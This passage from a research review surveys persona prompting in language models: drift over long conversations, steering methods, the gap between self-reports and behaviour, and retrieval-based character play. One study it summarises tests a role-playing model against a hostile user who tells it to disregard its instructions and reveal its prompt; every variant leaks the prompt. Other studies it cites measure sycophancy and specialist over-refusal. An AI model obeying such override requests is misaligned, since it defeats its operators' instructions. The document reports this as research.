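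Most people use chatbots for tasks, so a persona will be easier to maintain in a role-playing app than in an assistant used all day for spreadsheets.

### Repeating or amplifying the prompt

The simplest remedy is to repeat the system prompt. Li and colleagues inserted it, hidden from the user, before each user message with some probability. In the uniform case above, repeating a 200-token prompt every 2,000 tokens would hold its share of attention at 10%. In a 20,000-token conversation, the copies would take up 2,000 tokens.

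Classifier-free guidance instead amplifies the effect of the prompt on each word. The software runs the model twice, once with the system prompt s and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. For a possible next token w after the text x, the new score is

log p̂(w) = log p(w | x) + α [log p(w | x, s) − log p(w | x)]

and the software then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and larger values strengthen the prompt. Suppose a pirate can begin his reply with only two words, "Aye" or "Yes". Without the prompt, "Aye" has a probability of 1%, and with it 20%. At α = 2 the probability rises to 86%.

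The third method, split-softmax, is Li and colleagues' own and changes attention weights directly. When an attention head puts a share π of its attention on the system prompt, split-softmax raises that share to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on all other tokens to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10%. The relative weights within each group of tokens stay the same.

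All three methods made LLaMA2-chat-70B more faithful to its prompt, but also made it worse at MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Li and colleagues found that split-softmax gained at least as much stability as the other methods for a given loss on the exam. When they set each method to lower the exam result by about 0.5, guidance was very effective in the first round but not later. Split-softmax did better at the beginning of the conversation, and repetition did better towards the end. These comparisons used only five system prompts, one of each kind, in twenty pairings.

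The formula suggests that guidance weakens because it only multiplies whatever effect the system prompt still has. Both runs of the model read the same history, and once that history is full of ordinary replies, the system prompt makes little difference to the next word. If the prompt raises the probability of "Aye" only from 1.5% to 2%, then guidance with α = 2 still gives less than 3%.

The methods also differ in who can use them. Anyone who writes prompts can repeat one. Guidance requires access to the model's probabilities and roughly twice the computation. Split-softmax requires changes inside the model, so it isn't available to people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app.

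Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest shortening the history instead, by retrieving only the earlier turns relevant to the current message and placing them beside the persona description. This would apply retrieval-augmented generation to the conversation itself. They did not test it, and if a user asked about recipes, a retriever that returned only earlier recipes would bring back the part of the dialogue that shows the least of the persona.

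### System prompt strength

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, developed a version of guidance aimed at the default persona. They begin with a model that is supposed to be a six-year-old and, when someone asks for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. Their method compares the prompt for the intended persona with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". If z_sys and z_def are the model's raw scores for each possible next token under the two prompts, the new probabilities are

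softmax(z_sys + α (z_sys − z_def))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Ordinary prompting is now α = 0. Apart from the use of a default prompt in place of no prompt, this is the same calculation as classifier-free guidance with its α reduced by 1. Words that the assistant would be likely to use anyway lose ground, and words that only the persona would use gain.

Dong and colleagues call α the system prompt strength. They tested it on five open-weight models, and the gains were largest where the persona conflicted with being helpful. The first two rows below are for Qwen-2.5-14B playing students of different ability on school mathematics problems. The other two are for Llama-3.1-8B playing a specialist who should answer only questions in a given field.

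| Measure | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Weak student: correct answers | 91% | 31.5% | 11% |
| Strong student: correct answers | 92.5% | 90% | 75.5% |
| Specialist: off-topic questions refused | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| Specialist: questions in the field accepted | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |

With ordinary prompting, the weak student did almost as well as the strong one. Amplification produced a convincingly bad student, but at α = 2 it also made the good student worse. The specialist began to refuse questions it was meant to answer. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of legitimate questions stays stable or improves, but their results show it falling in all five models when the comparison is with the default prompt. Acceptance stays much higher when they replace the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as an assistant that answers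 everything regardless of its role. With that change and α = 2, Llama accepted 97% of questions in its field and refused 55% of plainly off-topic ones, but it refused fewer than 4% of disguised off-topic questions.

The method also helped with opinions and personality. On a benchmark covering 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk, raising α increased the effect of a single persona statement on Qwen-2.5-7B's answers, from a score of 0.60 to 0.73. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1. The method roughly doubles the amount of computation.

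None of their benchmarks is a long conversation, so it is unclear whether system prompt strength prevents drift or only gives the persona a stronger start. Results from a related method give some reason to doubt that it prevents drift. *DIAL* (2026) trains an adapter, a small add-on to a model, to reproduce the effect of classifier-free guidance without the second run. In a conversation of ten requests, its scores on requests two to ten averaged 0.65 points below those for the same requests asked separately. When half of the training examples began with a few unrelated earlier turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, whereas the original version's score had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn. But this improvement came from training the adapter's weights, not from text in the prompt.

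### Reminders on newer models

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested text-only remedies on four more recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another model played the friend. The 1,200 conversations had 28 turns each, half of them from the student. After every fourth turn, four models rated the latest excerpt on an 18-item clinical questionnaire for observers, without seeing the persona text. Total scores could range from 0 to 54, with higher scores meaning more visible symptoms.

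The researchers compared a control group with five interventions. Two used a short reminder telling the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it, and two repeated the entire persona text. In each pair, one was given on a fixed schedule and the other whenever the ratings had shifted far enough from the first rating. In the fifth, a separate model wrote a few sentences of instructions for the next reply, based on which behaviours had changed. Every intervention stayed in the prompt for only one reply.

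| Text added during the conversation | First rating | Last rating | Later decline slowed by |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after a shift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona text, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona text, after a shift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions about specific behaviours, after a shift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

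Without the interventions, the symptoms had largely disappeared by the end of the conversation, after only fourteen replies. So persona drift is not confined to the models of 2023, although these averages over four models don't show how much each one drifted. The percentages refer to the decline after the eighth turn, when the interventions could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, the specific instructions reduced the average fall from about 20 points to about 8.

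Repeating the persona text helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, ratings rose by 0.8 points on average across the intervals in which the model received the full text, and fell by 5.2 points across the others. The second figure includes the steep initial drop, before any intervention, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Short reminders made no significant difference for the student with moderate symptoms. Intervening only when the software detected a shift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, perhaps because the persona had already faded by then.

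A single reminder can be enough when the instruction is a simple rule. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B broke its word limit in the second and third turns as conflicting style requests accumulated, then obeyed it again after a reminder in the fourth. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout. A word limit needs no interpretation, whereas a model playing an inattentive student in a chat about school has to work out in every reply what that student would say next.

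The content of the user's messages may also matter. Leins and colleagues note that drift levelled off in earlier research on goal-directed conversations, and they suggest that a partner's requests can keep bringing the goal back into the text. In their own conversations, the friend never restated the student's condition. Interviews helped Lestat, possibly for the same reason, since the questions kept returning to him. If so, a task-focused conversation weakens the persona only when the tasks are unrelated to it.

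Some of the decline in these ratings may reflect an ordinary change of subject. A real student might also mention forgotten homework early on and then talk about something else, and the experiment has no human conversations for comparison. The 87% is also hard to interpret because the model that wrote the specific instructions received the scores on the same 18 questions that the researchers used to measure success. It could therefore instruct the simulated student to display particular symptoms next, which would raise the questionnaire score even if the student became no more convincing in other ways. Leins and colleagues describe this result as exploratory.

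## What a personality prompt changes: self-description and behaviour

Leins and colleagues had outside raters fill in a questionnaire about the student their models were playing. In most research on the personality of language models, the model fills in the questionnaire itself. Psychologists call such answers self-reports, and a prompt can easily change them. It is harder to tell whether the model's decisions change too, which is the third of the four tests.

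*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) examined this question in twelve post-trained models. The smallest was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

### Questionnaires and tasks

The models answered two questionnaires written for people. The Big Five Inventory has statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire covers self-control and pursuing goals. Each model rated every statement with a single number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

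A model's answer can depend on accidents of wording and chance, so Han and colleagues collected 27 answers per statement. They used three neutral system prompts (one of them empty), three temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and three runs of every combination. The behavioural tasks followed the same scheme:

- *Risk-taking.* The model learns how many of 32 face-down cards are good, how many are bad and what each is worth. It then decides how many to turn over. A bad card costs points and ends the game.
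- *Implicit bias.* The model assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, for example Black or White. The score reflects how lopsided the pairings are.
- *Honesty.* The model answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. Calibration compares the first rating with the model's actual accuracy, and consistency compares the two ratings.
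- *Sycophancy.* The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma from a user who prefers the opposite answer, and the score counts how often it switches.

Han and colleagues compared six of the smaller models before and after post-training. Post-training reduced the variability of their self-reports by about 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. The models also described themselves afterwards as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, much as people's do.

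### Self-reports and decisions

Research on people suggests the direction of most links between the traits and behaviour on the tasks. For instance, extraverts tend to take more risks, and agreeable people are more inclined to flatter. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' self-reports predicted their behaviour in the same direction.

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. If traits and tasks were unrelated, one would expect 5% at the usual threshold, or 10% at the looser one that the study also marks, so self-reports were not simply noise. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction expected from humans, when chance would give 50%. Higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the larger models, as it does in people, but with less in the smaller ones.

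Qwen3-235B did better, with 82% of its associations in the same direction as in humans. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither was clearly above chance. Larger models may be more coherent, but with twelve models there is a fair chance that one will stand out by luck.

The comparison is also odd because studies of people compare different people, whereas Han and colleagues compared runs of the same language model. They fitted a separate statistical model to each language model, testing, for example, whether GPT-4o gave in more often in runs where it rated itself slightly more agreeable. Post-training had removed much of the variation that such an analysis needs. A persona prompt creates far larger differences, which makes it a better test.

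### A prompt for agreeableness

For this test, Han and colleagues replaced the neutral prompts with persona text such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They tried three phrasings from earlier research, each with three sets of adjectives, and repeated the questionnaires and the sycophancy task.

They then used logistic regression to estimate, from a run's scores, the odds that the run had the agreeable prompt rather than a neutral one. The coefficient β is the change in the logarithm of those odds when a score rises by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

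For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95 (p < .001). With the other trait scores held constant, a run scoring one standard deviation higher had about 52 times (e^3.95) the odds of having come from the agreeable prompt, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 98%. For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = .67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and raises a probability of 50% to less than 51%. Chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this large about two times in three. The model's questionnaire answers were therefore a much better guide to which prompt it had received than its answers to the dilemmas.

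The result for sycophancy, however, depended on the phrasing. β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three phrasings, and the top value was highly significant. A coefficient of 0.32 would raise a probability of 50% to 58%, which is a small effect. A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on the card game under any phrasing. In the lay summary of the version for the 2026 ICML conference, *The Personality Illusion*, the researchers write that personality prompts have a "much weaker effect" on what a model does than on its self-description, which describes the results more accurately than saying the prompts have no effect on behaviour.

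These tasks also may not call for the traits in the prompt. A compassionate person might well hold firm on a moral dilemma, particularly if someone would get hurt. The card game comes with the odds and an instruction to maximise points, so there is a best number of cards to turn over, and a disciplined player has no reason to choose a different one. The prompt could have created a genuinely agreeable or disciplined character that these two tasks failed to detect.

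### Whether human categories fit

The expected links all come from human psychology, so their absence might only mean that the Big Five describe language models poorly. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questionnaire items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five dimensions that bore little relation to the Big Five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

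Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the judging models largely agreed about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings averaged only 0.09. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded than average. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, but that figure is uncertain with only 25 models, and self-reported verbosity did not predict how many words a model wrote.

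Replacing the human categories does not close the gap between self-report and behaviour. But Contreras studied default personas and gave the models no character to play, so the experiment leaves open whether an agreeable prompt fails to change behaviour or changes behaviour that nobody measured.

Some evidence suggests that human personality categories fit language models in some respects. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared models with high and low levels of each Big Five trait on standard benchmarks. In 14 of 19 comparisons, the difference was in the direction that psychology predicts. High openness helped on seven of eight benchmarks. However, the researchers induced the traits by manipulating activations, so the results are not evidence about prompts. Benchmark scores also measure ability more than choices.

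### Asking about the behaviour itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, accepts that the Big Five may be too broad to predict specific acts. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20. The paper's questions are instead based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. For example, a model rated its intention to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

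Eleven models answered these questions and did the four kinds of task, first in one conversation and then in separate ones. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour within each model, averaged over models. The last column adds personas, which are discussed below.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
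| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

Within one conversation, the average excluding implicit bias was 0.40, about as high as in people. For the Big Five, it was no more than 0.07 on the same tasks. For implicit bias, the more firmly a model declared that it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its pairings were. Psychologists sometimes find the same in people who are trying hard to suppress a prejudice.

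The sycophancy result disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the models' self-reports were similar in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in one was unrelated to that in the other (−0.02). In the shared conversation, the questionnaire was part of the history h, in the notation of the first section. A model that had just written that it intended to hold its ground then did so because that statement was in the text it was continuing.

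Qwen3-235B, the model that had succeeded in the earlier study, showed the sharpest drop. Its average correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across separate ones. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

Kocielnik and colleagues then tried to use personas to restore the link between self-description and behaviour. They gave the models 30 character descriptions chosen for variety in occupation, background and personality. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations, but none of the nine models that had no reliable link gained one. The personas weakened the link for honesty. The researchers warn that a company could give its assistants different personas that change how the assistants describe themselves but not how they behave.

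However, the study measured whether self-report and behaviour changed together, and a persona could in principle change behaviour without changing the questionnaire answers. A description of someone's job and family also has little bearing on how many cards a model should turn over.

### Posts written in character

The best-known evidence for prompted personality comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The researchers prompted models to show each Big Five trait at nine levels, using 104 adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", and then gave them a 300-item questionnaire. In eleven of twelve models, the rank correlation between the level requested and the score obtained averaged at least 0.80, where 1 means the two orders match exactly. Scores on the other traits mostly stayed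 the same. The models received each item separately, so earlier answers could not prime later ones as they did in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues.

Serapio-García and colleagues also checked more carefully than most researchers whether the questionnaire was a valid measure. Two different Big Five questionnaires gave almost unrelated results in models without post-training but agreed closely in GPT-4o, with an average correlation of 0.90. In the larger models, agreeableness scores were also related to scores on aggression scales as psychologists would expect. But the aggression scales are questionnaires too, so a model that has learned from human writing how agreeable people describe themselves could produce the whole pattern.

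Serapio-García and colleagues also went beyond questionnaires by having four models, including GPT-4o, write social media posts under 45 personality profiles, each combined with 50 short biographies. Each model wrote 56,250 posts, and the researchers rated the carry-over from prompt to post as excellent in all four. They conclude that shaped personality "verifiably influences LLM behavior" in such tasks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites the work for the broader claim that self-reports after steering can predict performance on later tasks. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), is a little more reserved and describes the style of a model's responses as able to mimic human traits.

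Writing in character is behaviour for a chatbot, since writing is nearly all a chatbot does. If a developer wants a companion that sounds warm and the prompt produces warm messages, the prompt has worked. The posts are as much behaviour as the moves in the card game, because the model also plays the game by writing a number.

The difference comes from the tasks. A model told that it is extremely talkative and then asked for a post only has to sound like a talkative person, with no competing consideration. In the sycophancy task, the model has to settle a dilemma, and the persona matters only if it changes a decision that the model would otherwise make on other grounds. The third test concerns decisions of this kind. The experiment with posts is good evidence that prompted traits carry over from questionnaires to free writing, but weak evidence about such decisions.

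### Personas in agents' choices

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) challenges *The Personality Illusion* more directly. In its experiments, agents foraged for food under threat from a predator. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested persona texts meant to produce different levels of risk tolerance. They gave each text in one set of eight to 50 agents. They then estimated a risk parameter from the agents' choices over the trials, so the measure did not rely on self-report.

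The agents' choices followed the personas closely. The rank correlation between the level in the text and the fitted parameter was 0.92 to 0.93 for texts modelled on the theory of planned behaviour and for direct statements such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". With Big Five wording, the correlation was still 0.88, but the range was narrower (0.07 to 0.92, against 0.00 to 1.35), and the wording had the unintended effect of changing how the agents learned from experience.

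A prompt can therefore change decisions substantially. This result is limited, however, because it comes from a single task, the researchers were looking for texts that would work, and those texts described the disposition the task measured. Han and colleagues had set a more demanding test, since they prompted for agreeableness and looked for sycophancy, which a model would have to infer from the prompt.

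The experiments in the previous section only partly fit this reading. Dong and colleagues' weak-student persona still solved most of its mathematics problems, although its prompt also described what the task measured. But that persona had to overcome the default habit of answering correctly, and an agent foraging for food has no habit that strong. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that fictional characters answered more harmful requests than the default persona did, although the prompts did not instruct them to.

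*Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of clinical decisions by groups of agents, cites earlier work in which the story framing a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. The persona effects that remained when the story changed came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions.

This favours persona descriptions like "Ines reports her own mistakes, even when nobody would notice" over ones like "Ines is honest". But the longer sentence covers only mistakes, so a developer who also wants Ines to give frank opinions would have to add a line saying so or rely on the model to infer it.

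## Playing a character from retrieved documents

Persona text seems to affect decisions most when it describes specific acts, but no developer can list every act in advance. Scripts, novels and fan encyclopaedias already record how a fictional character spoke and acted in hundreds of situations, and retrieval-augmented generation can search them for a passage relevant to the current message.

### Scenes from the script

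In *ChatHaruhi*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) built chatbots of 32 characters this way. The name comes from Haruhi Suzumiya, a schoolgirl in a Japanese animated series. At the time, most people who wanted a role-playing chatbot told ChatGPT to act like the character and to know everything the character knew. That instruction adds no knowledge, so a model that has only vague knowledge of the series plays the character vaguely and still sounds much like it does by default.

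For each character, the developers collected scenes in which someone speaks to the character and the character replies. When a user wrote a message, the software retrieved the scenes whose embeddings were most similar to the message's and added them to the prompt, up to a limit of 1,500 tokens for GPT-3.5. The method was most useful for characters ChatGPT had little information about, such as Li Yunlong, a commander in a Chinese war drama. The developers found that the chatbot could imitate him effectively when the prompt included suitable scenes.

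Scenes convey a character's style more precisely than a description does. A model told to be "pedantic" could be pedantic in many ways. Several of the character's own replies narrow the range, because a language model continues the text it is given, and the most likely continuation is another reply with the same vocabulary, sentence length and verbal habits. Retrieval can also find scenes that fit the current conversation, so if a user makes an outlandish claim, the search can return a scene in which the character reacts to one.

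In one published example, ChatGPT played Sheldon Cooper, the conceited physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*, and answered a question about geography. With instructions alone, it gave a textbook definition followed by a boast about Sheldon's mastery of the subject. With retrieved scenes, its Sheldon dismissed borders as arbitrary on a "pale blue dot" and ended the conversation because it was time for his regular Chinese takeaway.

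The default persona still interfered. Post-trained models often have to produce several different titles or options, and the developers found that the models avoided repeating text from the prompt. The developers therefore had to instruct the model to reuse the character's original lines. A short description of the personality at the end of the instructions also helped, and the replies were quite sensitive to its wording.

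The abstract of *ChatHaruhi* claims that automatic and human evaluations showed an improvement, but the body of the paper describes both as still in progress. The evidence therefore consists of examples, including one failure. Wang Duoyu, the hero of a Chinese comedy film, has to spend a fortune within a month without telling anyone why, and the chatbot playing him could not keep his secret well. Keeping it requires deciding what to withhold, and scenes from the film may even have made that harder by putting the secret into the prompt.

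ChatHaruhi also limited the conversation history to 1,200 tokens, or about six to ten rounds, so the retrieved scenes could take up more of the prompt than the history did, however long the conversation lasted. The limit removed the user's earlier messages from the prompt, but it might also have kept the persona from drifting. Li and colleagues did not test whether it did.

### Sample lines and a hostile user

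Rupprecht, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *RAGs to Riches*, tested whether sample lines help a persona withstand pressure. They kept the same hand-picked lines in the prompt for every message, so their method involves no search, despite the title. They borrowed from RAG only the idea that the text should add something the model didn't learn in training. They transcribed the lines from recordings, choosing events later than the training data where possible, and labelled the longer ones as angry, happy or neutral. They also sorted catchphrases by use, such as opening a reply or emphasising a point.

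Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, played Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Ellen DeGeneres and Elon Musk. About 100 words in each prompt did not come from the person being played. For Trump, they included lines in which he refuses to reveal his starting prompt and denies knowing how to program. The researchers compared this prompt with one that had a more conventional set of examples and one with no examples.

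Half of the questions in the hostile-user test were about the person being played. The others tried to break the role by asking for debugged code, translations, technical reasoning, poems or advice on illegal activity. In one message, the user told the model to disregard its instructions and explain its starting prompt. All three versions of Trump revealed the prompt despite orders not to. The versions with conventional examples and with no examples also dropped his voice, while the version with labelled lines began "Look, I'm going to tell you something, folks" and described its instructions in Trump's manner. When the user asked for help with code, every version complied, but again only the one with labelled lines stayed in character.

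Under pressure, the model kept the character's manner but broke the rule, even though the prompt contained sample lines that followed it. The prompt also included a statement that all restrictions were lifted and that the model was free to answer any question, which probably made the rule harder to maintain. A larger and newer model might have kept the rule.

To measure the effect of the sample lines, Rupprecht and colleagues calculated the share of tokens in a reply that also occurred in those lines, ignoring punctuation and very common words. In the hostile-user test, the share was 12.4% with their method and 9.3% with conventional examples. This measures borrowed vocabulary, so a reply full of catchphrases scores well even if the person being portrayed would never have agreed to the request.

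The researchers also had two language models vote on which replies seemed most authentic. A GPT model cast 595 votes for the labelled lines, 165 for conventional examples and 191 for no examples (the last figure is the sum across question categories; the paper prints a total of 546). A Qwen model divided its votes almost equally among the three. It is unclear what a vote meant, because the paper's description of the procedure says the judges picked the reply most likely to come from a language model, but its results section interprets a vote as a sign that the reply seemed human. If the description is right, the GPT model's votes count against the method.

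### Questions that a character file can answer

Good dialogue is hard to collect for many characters, so Park and colleagues built their dataset, CharacterRAG, from encyclopaedia articles on Namuwiki, a Korean wiki. It covers 15 characters from Japanese comics and animation. Annotators rewrote the articles from each character's point of view and removed material that could disrupt the role, such as popularity polls and editors' speculation. They also wrote 450 questions with answers, 30 for each character.

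The table shows how many of these questions three models answered correctly. Amadeus is the researchers' own retrieval method.

| Model | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Amadeus |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.6% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 27.6% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.9% | 78.4% | 78.9% |

Plain RAG accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With GPT-4.1, Amadeus answers six more of the 450 questions correctly than plain RAG does. Web search worked much worse than the prepared documents. A method that supplements retrieval with search results reached 70% accuracy with GPT-4.1. If a developer only needs a character to know its own biography, an ordinary search of a clean document works well.

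### Traits that no passage states

Plain RAG had more trouble with the question from the first section about whether Tanjiro Kamado was comfortable approaching someone he was interested in. It retrieved the passage about his favourite food. The model answered that approaching people came naturally to him but could get awkward because his nostrils flared when he was hiding his feelings, as he did in front of the food.

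The search found that passage because it compares texts by topic. The question is about interest and openness, and the passage describes someone hiding how much he wants something. The same comparison can miss a scene that shows a trait without naming it. Suppose the file on Ines, the ship's purser from the first section, also described a stormy night when she heard crying and knocked on a stranger's cabin door. That scene would be excellent evidence of whether she approaches strangers, but its words are about a storm, a corridor and a cabin, so its embedding may be far from that of a question about starting conversations. Retrieving more passages helps only if the search ranks the right one fairly high.

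Amadeus handles such questions in three steps, without any training:

1. *Splitting.* The software makes each chunk as long as the longest paragraph in the character's document and lets neighbouring chunks overlap by half that length. It attaches the headings above the passage to each chunk. A fight scene thus carries the labels "Tanjiro Kamado's actions in the story" and "The death of his family", which tell the model when and why the fight took place.
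2. *Selection.* The software goes through the chunks in order of similarity to the question. For each one, GPT-4.1 outputs "True" if the character's values or psychological traits can clearly be inferred from it in a way that helps to answer the question, and "False" otherwise. The search stops after two suitable chunks or after 30 attempts. If it has found none, the software falls back on the most similar chunks.
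3. *Extraction.* GPT-4.1 writes a summary of the character's beliefs, values and psychological traits from the selected chunks. The summary goes into the prompt with the passages.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with Yui Hirasawa, a cheerful guitarist in a school band, and the question "Are you confident that everything will work out?" In the selected passages, she assures a worried friend that she will pass her exams and, at a music festival, declares her band better than the professionals "because we're together". From these passages, GPT-4.1 extracted the belief that people can achieve anything together. Yui then answered that things would work out somehow, especially with her friends around.

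With Amadeus, Tanjiro's answer was about calling people by name, treating them warmly and being honest about his curiosity. Under both plain RAG and Amadeus, he claimed to be comfortable approaching people, but Amadeus improved the answer by giving reasons that fit his character.

Fourteen people rated samples of the extracted traits against their source passages, giving an average of just over 3.9 out of 5. However, the selection step passes only the 30 most similar scenes to GPT-4.1, so it can miss a telling scene that ranks 31st. It can also require 30 calls to a language model for one user message before the character begins to answer, although a developer could avoid much of this work by extracting traits in advance.

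### Sixty letters and seventy-five

Questions outside a character's file have no answer key, so Park and colleagues used personality tests. GPT-4.1 played each character and answered 60 questions from a version of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test that assigns people one of two letters on each of four scales, such as E for extraverted or I for introverted. A language model converted the answers into ratings, and the researchers compared the resulting type with the one visitors to a website had voted for. They did the same with 120 questions on the Big Five, reducing the result for each trait to one of two letters.

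Fifteen characters with four letters each make 60 letters. Plain RAG got 21 wrong and 39 right (65%), while Amadeus got 9 wrong and 51 right (85%). The Big Five uses five letters per character, or 75 in total. By the researchers' count, plain RAG got 54 of these right and Amadeus got 61. The last column below gives the best score a program could get by outputting the same type for every character.

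| Test | Plain RAG | Amadeus | Same type for everyone |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| MBTI, 60 letters | 39 (65%) | 51 (85%) | 38 (63.3%), with ENFP |
| Big Five, 75 letters | 54 (72%) | 61 (81.3%) | 48 (64%), with RCUEI |

Guessing each letter at random would get about half of them right. Always answering ENFP does better because the sample contains many characters of that type, and plain RAG got only one more letter right than this fixed answer. On this test, plain retrieval provided hardly any usable information about personality, even though it answered 91% of the factual questions.

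Amadeus did better than plain RAG on the MBTI for eight characters and worse for one, with six ties, so the improvement is probably not due to chance. But two characters, the volleyball player Tobio Kageyama and Yui, account for half of the net gain. The strongest competing method, RAPTOR, which also retrieves summaries of passages, got 46 letters right. On the Big Five, the two methods gave nine of the fifteen characters the same type. Plain RAG's total there should also be 53, because the researchers counted only one of its two wrong letters for Anya Forger.

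The website's votes are a questionable standard. Voters judge a character from the comic or the series, while the model works from a document. Voters also have to choose a letter even when a character is near the middle of a scale, so a tiny difference in the model's answers can turn a correct letter into a wrong one.

The characters' fame is a more serious problem. GPT-4.1 answered half of the factual questions without any documents, so it had learned a good deal about these characters in training. Its training data may also have included discussions of their personality types. Park and colleagues did not give the personality tests to a model without retrieval, so nobody can tell how many of the 51 letters came from the documents. An original character described only in the developer's private files would provide a cleaner test.

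The tests also measure self-description rather than behaviour. When the researchers added the three steps one at a time, the number of wrong MBTI letters fell from 21 to 19 with the new splitting, to 15 with selection and to 9 with extraction. Half of the gain thus came from extraction, the step that puts the traits into words. Telling the model that Yui is optimistic and then asking whether she is optimistic resembles the experiments in the previous section, where trait words easily changed questionnaire answers. Amadeus does solve a real problem by finding the right words in a long document, but these tests don't show whether Yui would then take an optimistic risk.

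### Summaries, graphs and finished answers

Retrieval is one of several ways to give a model the same information about a character. In *Beyond Simple Personas*, Pal and Traum (2025) compared four of them, using characters from museum exhibits. Sergeant Blackwell, a virtual soldier with a sarcastic sense of humour, answered visitors' questions at the Cooper-Hewitt museum in New York in 2006 and 2007. Ada and Grace were twin guides at the Museum of Science in Boston, one enthusiastic and the other more analytical. For each exhibit, the researchers had visitors' questions and the writers' prepared answers.

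GPT-4o played the characters in three ways. In the first, the prompt contained a prose summary of all the questions and answers. In the second, it contained a knowledge graph, which is a list of statements in the form (subject, relation, object). Ines's file would yield entries such as (Ines, refused, bribe). In the third, which used RAG, software found the three earlier questions most similar to the visitor's and added them to the prompt with their answers. The fourth method used NPCEditor, the software that had run the original exhibits. It selects an existing answer instead of generating one.

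According to Pal and Traum, the knowledge graph notably reduced invented statements and kept the answers relevant. RAG gave fast, fluent replies. The summary also kept answers relevant but led to more invented statements than the graph, perhaps because flowing prose gives the model more to embellish than a list of separate statements does. The graph and the summary stay in the prompt for every question, whereas RAG supplies only three answers, which may all be irrelevant.

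The measure of invention favours cautious characters, though. The detection software had all of a character's known lines and looked for claims that those lines did not support. A character who gives a new opinion that fits its personality may therefore score worse than one who sticks to the file. This is reasonable for a museum guide, because visitors should not hear invented facts about an exhibit. But the second of the four tests is whether a trait carries over to new topics, and a character can pass it only by going beyond the file.

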